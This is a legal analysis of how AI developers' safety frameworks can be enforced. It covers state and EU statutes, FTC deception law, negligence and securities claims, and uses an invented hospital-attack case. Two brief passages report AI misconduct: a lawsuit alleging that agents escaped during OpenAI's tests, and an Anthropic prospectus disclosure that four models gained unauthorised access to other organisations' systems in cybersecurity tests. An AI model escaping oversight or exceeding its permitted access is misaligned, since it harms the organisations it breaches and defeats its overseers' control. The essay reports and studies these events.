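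The original bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final Act omits this rule. The rule would have let a court decide whether a release was too dangerous, regardless of what the developer's framework allowed.

New York is stricter than California in other ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, rather than 15 days, and a repeated violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million. The state is also setting up a rulemaking office within its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could require more detail from developers, which would make a vague framework harder to defend. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

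Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties based on a model's risk, whatever the developer has promised in its framework. A developer whose general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes a systemic risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

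A code of practice calls for the framework. Independent experts drafted the code with the industry and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, or it has to show this some other way.

Signatories must write a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, follow it, and assess at least once a year whether it is still adequate. They must define in advance which risks they will accept, explain why, and proceed with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. They send the framework to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it helps to deal with the risks. Compared with California's law, this gives the regulator more information but may give the public less.

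Under the Act, the Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and have independent experts evaluate a model. It can also require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Members of the public can't bring a case under these provisions, although companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office.

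### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

The US Congress can override state laws, but it had not overridden these laws by early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at limiting state AI regulation. The order directed federal officials to challenge state laws in court, but a president can't repeal them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions the order as part of a continuing dispute over who should govern AI.

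In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed blocking state AI laws for three years. One safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Barmann reported that a comprehensive bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress in mid-November.

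Blocking state laws for three years, as one draft would, would let developers treat their safety frameworks as voluntary again, unless Congress put a similar duty to follow them in federal law. The duty of care in the Senate draft would let a court or regulator ask whether a developer had been careful enough, even if it had followed its framework exactly.

### Is it enough to follow a weak framework?

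A French vigilance plan must contain reasonable measures, whereas California and New York require a framework without requiring its measures to be reasonable.

| | French vigilance law | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company follow its own document? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| Can anyone challenge the document as too weak? | Yes, if its measures are not reasonable | Only if it omits a required subject | Much as in California, though a new office can add rules | Yes, and the duty to mitigate risk applies anyway |
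| Who enforces it? | Anyone with a sufficient interest | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| What is the main sanction? | An order to comply, often with a daily penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal of the model |

A developer's framework might say, "If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, senior managers will consider additional safeguards." If a model crosses that threshold and the managers meet for an hour and decide that no safeguards are necessary, the developer has kept its promise under SB 53. A French judge applying a similar law could ask whether an hour's discussion was a reasonable measure against such a danger. The Commission could ignore the framework's wording and ask whether the developer had mitigated the risk.

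SB 53 therefore penalises a developer for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one, which encourages weak promises. Climate litigation creates the same incentive, and some companies responded by saying nothing. A large AI developer can't do that in California, because it has to publish something on every required subject and publicly explain any change that weakens it. Customers, employees and journalists can then compare it with other developers. It is doubtful that this pressure is enough, since Anthropic publicly gave up its promise to pause.

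SB 53 is tougher than the French law in one respect. A developer that violates its framework owes a penalty even if it later rewrites the framework, whereas the French law only required TotalEnergies to complete its plan.

The EU's phrase "state-of-the-art" suggests judging quality by comparing a developer with the best of its competitors. That should be easier in AI than in oil, because only about a dozen companies publish frameworks, and they cover much the same dangers. But the comparison has the weakness that Burgers saw in judging oil companies by their industry's usual practice. If every developer loosens its framework because the others might, the benchmark falls too.

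The regulator also needs to know what a model can do. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Commission can have a model tested, so it doesn't have to depend on the developer's own account.

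## Suing over an AI safety framework without a special statute

Only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, and most US states have no similar law. Anyone else who wants to hold a developer to its safety framework has to use general law. That leaves three of the routes claimants have tried against oil companies and airlines: deception, the duty of care, and promises to investors.

An invented case shows how each would work. In its framework, a developer promises not to release a model that can break into well-defended networks unless a monitoring system is running to block such use. Tests in March show that a new model can do this. The monitoring system won't be ready until June, but the developer releases the model in April and writes on its website that it has followed its framework. In May, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital loses $40 million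 in revenue, and a patient suffers a permanent injury because his ambulance has to drive to another city.

### Deception and the record on privacy promises

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. It must also show that the deception is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use it. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

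The sentence on the developer's website is the easiest to sue over, because it was false when the developer published it. The framework is a promise about future conduct, and breaking a promise doesn't prove that it was misleading when made. But the developer left the framework online after the release, so a customer who read it in late April would have thought that a monitoring system was running.

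The FTC has long dealt with promises like this. In the 1990s websites began publishing privacy policies, mostly without a law requiring them to, and the agency treated breaking one as deception. Its first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, which had told members that it would not share their information without permission and then disclosed it to advertisers. In 2012 the FTC put Facebook under an order for telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

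Privacy policies resemble safety frameworks in that the company writes the text and can change it, and few customers read it. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) argues that the Federal Trade Commission's privacy settlements came to work much like case law, because companies' lawyers studied them to learn what the FTC would accept. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a safety framework. But nearly all of those companies settled, so courts have rarely tested the FTC's legal theory, and a large AI developer might prefer to go to court.

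The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting customers their money back. It can get an order, often lasting 20 years, and then penalties if the company violates it. In 2020, the video service Zoom settled a case about false encryption claims and had to let an outside assessor check its security every two years. A similar order against the invented developer would not help the hospital, but it would be worth more than a small fine because it would make a voluntary promise binding and add outside checks.

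### Does anyone rely on a safety framework?

A developer could argue that its framework isn't material, because nobody chooses a chatbot by reading a document about catastrophic risk. The FTC presumes that an express claim about a product matters to consumers, but a company can rebut the presumption. This developer weakened its argument by mentioning the framework in the release announcement rather than publishing it only on a policy page.

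Business customers are more likely to rely on a safety framework. A bank that wants to give a model access to its systems may ask how the developer tests and secures it, and may choose a supplier partly based on the answer. A 2023 FTC demand to OpenAI shows what evidence the agency looks for. According to the law firm FKKS, the FTC asked for OpenAI's public statements about its products' risks and limitations, any research on what consumers understood, and details of how OpenAI marketed its products to businesses.

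State consumer laws apply similar tests, and California's covers much more than conventional advertising. In the 1990s Nike answered reports of abuse in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and university officials. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, alleging that these statements were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that such statements could count as commercial speech because Nike was describing its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Nike had misled anyone. The Paris judges in the TotalEnergies advertising case took a much narrower view, excluding statements on the company's corporate pages.

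A private claimant in California also has to show that she lost money because of the deception. A subscriber paying $20 a month would have to say that she would not have subscribed, or would have paid less, if she had known about the missing monitoring system. Few subscribers could say that truthfully. The Attorney General doesn't have to show that anyone lost money, only that the public was likely to be deceived, and he can ask for penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted violations by the number of misleading communications. That total is far larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

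### When hedged wording defeats the claim

The invented framework contains an unusually firm promise. Developers often write something softer, and the wording changes what a regulator would have to prove.

| Promise in the framework | What would make it misleading | Prospects in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| We will not release the model unless monitoring is running | Releasing it without monitoring while the promise is still online | Good |
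| We aim to have monitoring running before release | Having no serious plan to do so | Depends on internal records |
| We may release without monitoring if a competitor has done so | No competitor had done so | Good if the condition was not met |
| Senior managers will consider whether to require monitoring | The managers never considered it | Poor |

A qualification works only if readers would notice and understand it. Under the FTC's approach, one deep in a long document doesn't correct a clear claim in a headline. If the developer said "we followed our framework", it could not defend that claim by pointing to a clause on page 30 that allowed exceptions, unless it had used the exception and said so.

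Other hedges are hard to challenge because they are so broad. Anthropic explains on its Transparency Hub how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. That phrase covers both commitments it has met and commitments it hasn't, so a claimant would need a more specific statement about a particular safeguard.

If the developer rewrote the framework in March, before the release, the deception claim would probably fail. A customer who had already bought a year's access because of the monitoring promise might still have an argument. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning for applying a weakened privacy policy to information it had collected under the old one. The customer's argument would be similar but weaker, because she had not given the developer anything that it then used in a way it had promised not to.

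### What regulators are investigating

The FTC is already investigating the safety practices of OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, after security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. The agency subpoenaed both companies two weeks later. A spokesperson confirmed that the investigation concerned potential consumer protection violations and had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

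Most of what is known about the demands comes from an unnamed source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The source did not mention safety frameworks, but the FTC could build a deception case by comparing what a company said in its marketing with what its safeguard records show it did. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The FTC makes such demands before it decides whether to sue.

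Enforcement through the FTC also depends on who runs it and what they want. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report incidents immediately. FTC commissioners voted 2-0 to seek public comment on a proposed policy statement about state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, and others asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. They want the FTC to police genuine deception but oppose government efforts to dictate what private speakers may say (EFF 2026). Lying about running a monitoring system would easily count as genuine deception.

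State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. On 14 October eight of them sued OpenAI in separate state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the suits share the same lawyers and contain large identical passages. The states say that OpenAI calls ChatGPT safe even though it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI responds that it has built industry-leading protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. Materiality should be easy to show in these cases because they concern a product's safety for its users, and a parent who reads that a chatbot is safe for teenagers will be influenced by that claim.

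California's November suit over the attack on Hugging Face is closer to the invented case. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately removed protections during those tests and, for weeks, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If he can prove both the assurance and the conduct, the assurance was false when OpenAI gave it. OpenAI's best defense may be that its customers were buying released models and may not have cared how it tested experimental ones. The suit's second claim, public nuisance, avoids that problem because it depends on the danger OpenAI allegedly created for the public, regardless of what the company said.

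### A framework as evidence of what care requires

The injured patient was not the developer's customer, and nobody misled him. In most US states he would sue for negligence, and would have to prove that the developer owed him a duty of care, breached it and so caused his injury. The hospital would face an extra difficulty, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost income after a gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage.

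The framework would help the patient in three ways. It shows that the developer foresaw this kind of attack, which matters because courts are reluctant to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime. It also names a precaution, and shows that the developer itself considered that precaution practical and worthwhile.

Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that negligence is a poor fit for advanced AI because victims will often struggle to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. He prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms however careful it was. A framework that promised a particular safeguard would partly solve the victim's problem, but only for the safeguards the developer chose to list.

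Courts disagree about how much weight a company's own rules deserve. In Dillenbeck v City of Los Angeles (1968), California's Supreme Court held that a jury could consider an employer's safety rules as evidence of what care required. In Gilson v Metropolitan Opera (2005), New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. Under the New York approach, the patient would first have to show that a reasonably careful developer would have had monitoring in place, and the framework would then add little to his case.

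The patient could also argue that the developer took on a duty by making the promise. American law can hold a company liable for carelessly performing a protective task it volunteered for. The usual example is a company that agrees to inspect a building's lifts and does it badly. But the claimant normally has to show that the undertaking increased the danger or that somebody relied on it. The patient had never heard of the framework, so he did not rely on it himself. His argument would be stronger if the hospital had put off buying its own defences because it trusted the developer's monitoring.

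Some frameworks also contain advice for other companies, such as the industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A claimant could use them as an expert opinion about what careful developers do. Anthropic would reply that it recommends these measures only if everyone adopts them. That is a fair reading of the document, but it explains why Anthropic might not act alone without settling whether a careful company should adopt the measures anyway.

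### Can a developer use its framework as a defence?

Shell defeated part of the claim against it by pointing to its own target, and an AI developer could oppose a request for a preventive order in the same way. If campaigners feared that the developer would release its next model without monitoring, it could point to a framework that required monitoring and a record of applying that framework to its last three models. The developer in the hypothetical example would lose this defence in April.

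After an accident, the defence is much weaker. A company can't set its own standard of care, so following its framework shows at most that it took the matter seriously. Following the practice of the whole industry is better evidence of reasonable care, but even that is not conclusive. In a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners responsible anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a necessary precaution.

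This helps answer the worry that developers will all weaken their frameworks together. If every developer released models without monitoring, a jury could still find them all careless. But the jury would need evidence that monitoring was available, affordable and effective, and most people qualified to give that evidence work or have worked for the developers.

### The missing number

Milieudefensie lost in The Hague mainly because nobody could say by what percentage Shell had to cut its emissions. There is no agreed numerical standard for AI developers either, and the field lacks even an equivalent of the global figure that climate science provides for emissions cuts.

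The Shell claimants had to work out one company's share of a global task. The patient doesn't need a number like that, because he is asking a court to decide after the event whether one company was careful on one occasion, and whether the safeguard was running is a yes-or-no question. Most AI safety measures don't have to be shared out among companies, since a developer can monitor its own model completely, whatever anyone else does.

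The difficulty returns if monitoring exists but works badly. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a month to use the model for an attack. A system that blocks 95 percent of them lets 500 through, and one that blocks 99 percent lets 100 through. A court asked to prohibit the release in advance would have to decide which rate is good enough. If the framework specifies 99 percent, the judge can at least ask whether the developer has met that figure. If the developer has promised only "adequate" monitoring, the judge is in nearly the same position as the court in The Hague, with expert witnesses on both sides and no standard for choosing between them.

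### Would criminals have used another model?

Developers can also make the substitution argument, that a rival would have released the same model. In a negligence case, this is an argument about causation. A careless driver is not excused because another driver might have hit the same pedestrian. But if the criminals could have attacked the hospital just as easily with a competitor's model, the patient may not be able to show that this release caused the harm.

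Whether the attack would have succeeded without the developer's model can be tested fairly directly, unlike the effect of withdrawing a barrel of oil. Suppose experts repeat the attack on a copy of the hospital's network. The developer's model succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, and the best alternative available in May succeeds in 40. About 50 of the 90 successes, or 56 percent, would not have happened without the developer's model, which is just enough to show that the release more likely than not caused the harm. If the alternative succeeds in 50 attempts, the figure falls to 44 percent and the claim may fail. The patient therefore wins on causation only if the model at least doubled the chance of a successful attack. American courts sometimes apply a similar doubling test when someone blames a disease on a chemical. Real evidence would be messier, because the criminals might also have tried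 again or chosen another hospital.

The largest difference from climate litigation is that harm involving an AI model may be easier to trace. CO2 from one company's fuel mixes with everyone else's, so no flood can be traced to a particular refinery. A developer that runs its model on its own servers may have logs showing which account was used to plan an attack and what the model did. A court can order the developer to hand over its logs, but they may not exist if it published the model for anyone to download and run.

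Some AI harm is much more like climate change. If many models each help write a small share of the world's fraudulent emails, a victim can't tell which one wrote hers, and removing one model might change nothing. Claims about a race between developers would also be very hard to prove, because the plaintiff would have to show that one company's early release made its competitors less careful and that their carelessness injured somebody.

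A request to delay a release also brings back the substitution argument in its original form. If a court had postponed the hypothetical release from April to June, and a rival had released an equally capable model without monitoring in May, the order would have protected the hospital for about a month. But models are less interchangeable than barrels of oil, and the rival might instead have had better safeguards or needed another year to release a comparable model.

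A more basic limit of negligence law is that a person must be injured before suing for compensation. For the disasters that frameworks are meant to prevent, a lawsuit after the injury may come far too late, and the developer may not have enough money to pay. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. This would give developers a reason to prevent harm too large for them to pay for, but judges would have to estimate how close each accident came to disaster.

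### Safety statements in Anthropic's share offering

Investors became more important as possible claimants in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

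The law is stricter on share offerings than on most corporate statements. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, buyers can claim compensation from the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. The 1995 law that protects forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, although courts may still take specific warnings into account. An opinion such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate" can also mislead. The Supreme Court held in Omnicare (2015) that a company may be liable if it doesn't believe the opinion it states, or if it omits facts showing that the opinion had little basis. This test is close to the Australian one that ACCR failed to satisfy against Santos.

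If Anthropic's registration statement contained a false statement about safety, and the share price fell to $73 after the truth came out, buyers of the offered shares could claim up to $9.8 billion. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that part of the fall had other causes.

Proving a falsehood would be hard, because the document is full of warnings. Anthropic wrote that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its ability to develop and apply safety measures, and that it might become less able to measure how well its models are aligned with its intentions. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. That disclosure was prudent, because in 2021 a federal appeal court in California allowed investors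 to sue Google's parent company, which had warned that security problems might happen without mentioning one it had already found.

The company's general statements about safety would be hard to challenge for a different reason. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". The same appeal court held in 2017 that Hewlett-Packard had not misled investors by publishing an ethics code that its chief executive then broke, because such codes are aspirational. Courts take specific claims more seriously. The coal company Massey Energy had told investors that safety came first and cited its accident record. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, a judge let the shareholders' claim proceed, and the case settled for $265 million.

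Critics think the prospectus gives the wrong picture in other ways. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He reads it as promising to host outside evaluators but to slow development only if the whole industry does. Neither criticism amounts to a claim that investors were misled. A shareholder would do better to watch the promise about evaluators, because anyone can check whether they still have access.

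The warnings could still hurt Anthropic in another court. When a developer tells investors that its safety measures may not keep up, it also gives accident victims evidence that it foresaw the danger. The claimants against Shell used its cautionary note to investors in much the same way.

Shareholders could also sue the directors. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires directors to set up a way to monitor the risks most important to the business. In 2019 its Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose board had no system for overseeing food safety when contaminated products killed three people. A board that never asked whether promised safeguards were in place might be liable on the same basis, but one that asked and then made a poor decision probably wouldn't be.

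As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Members of the public can't enforce this duty, but shareholders in a listed company can if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, the threshold is about 24,000 shares. The legal test would be a bigger obstacle, because courts uphold an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

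### Would liability make developers promise less?

The developer in the invented case is open to a deception claim because it promised something specific. A rival that had no monitoring and had never mentioned any could have released the same model without misleading anyone. Lawyers will notice this, as they did when climate claims became riskier and some companies deleted or softened theirs.

The history of privacy policies suggests that the effect would be real but limited. Companies responded to the FTC's cases by writing long policies that gave them wide freedom to use people's data, but they kept publishing policies, partly because a 2003 California law required commercial websites to post one and comply with it. SB 53 now requires much the same of large AI developers. Such laws keep companies publishing these documents but don't make the commitments in them ambitious.

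Courts can reduce the incentive to promise less by penalising false statements of fact rather than missed aims. A developer that writes "we expect monitoring to be ready by June" and then openly reports a delay has misled nobody. If judges treated every missed aim as a deception, developers would stop publishing aims. The claim that the developer had followed its framework is different, because the developer knew in April whether it was true. Penalising false claims of that kind gives companies a reason to check their facts before a release and hardly any reason to promise less.

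New York's rule about internal standards also protects ambitious promises, since a company can't be penalised in negligence for aiming higher than the law requires. But the rule deprives victims of useful evidence. California's approach seems better for AI for now, because juries have few other ways to learn what a careful developer does. A judge can tell the jury that a broken promise is only one piece of evidence.

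Other rules don't depend on promises. The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In a 2015 case against the hotel group Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that this power covers careless data security. Negligence law also applies to companies that have published nothing. If the developer had deleted its monitoring promise in March, it would probably have escaped the deception claim. But its test results would still show that it knew what the model could do, and the patient could still ask a jury whether a careful company would have released the model.
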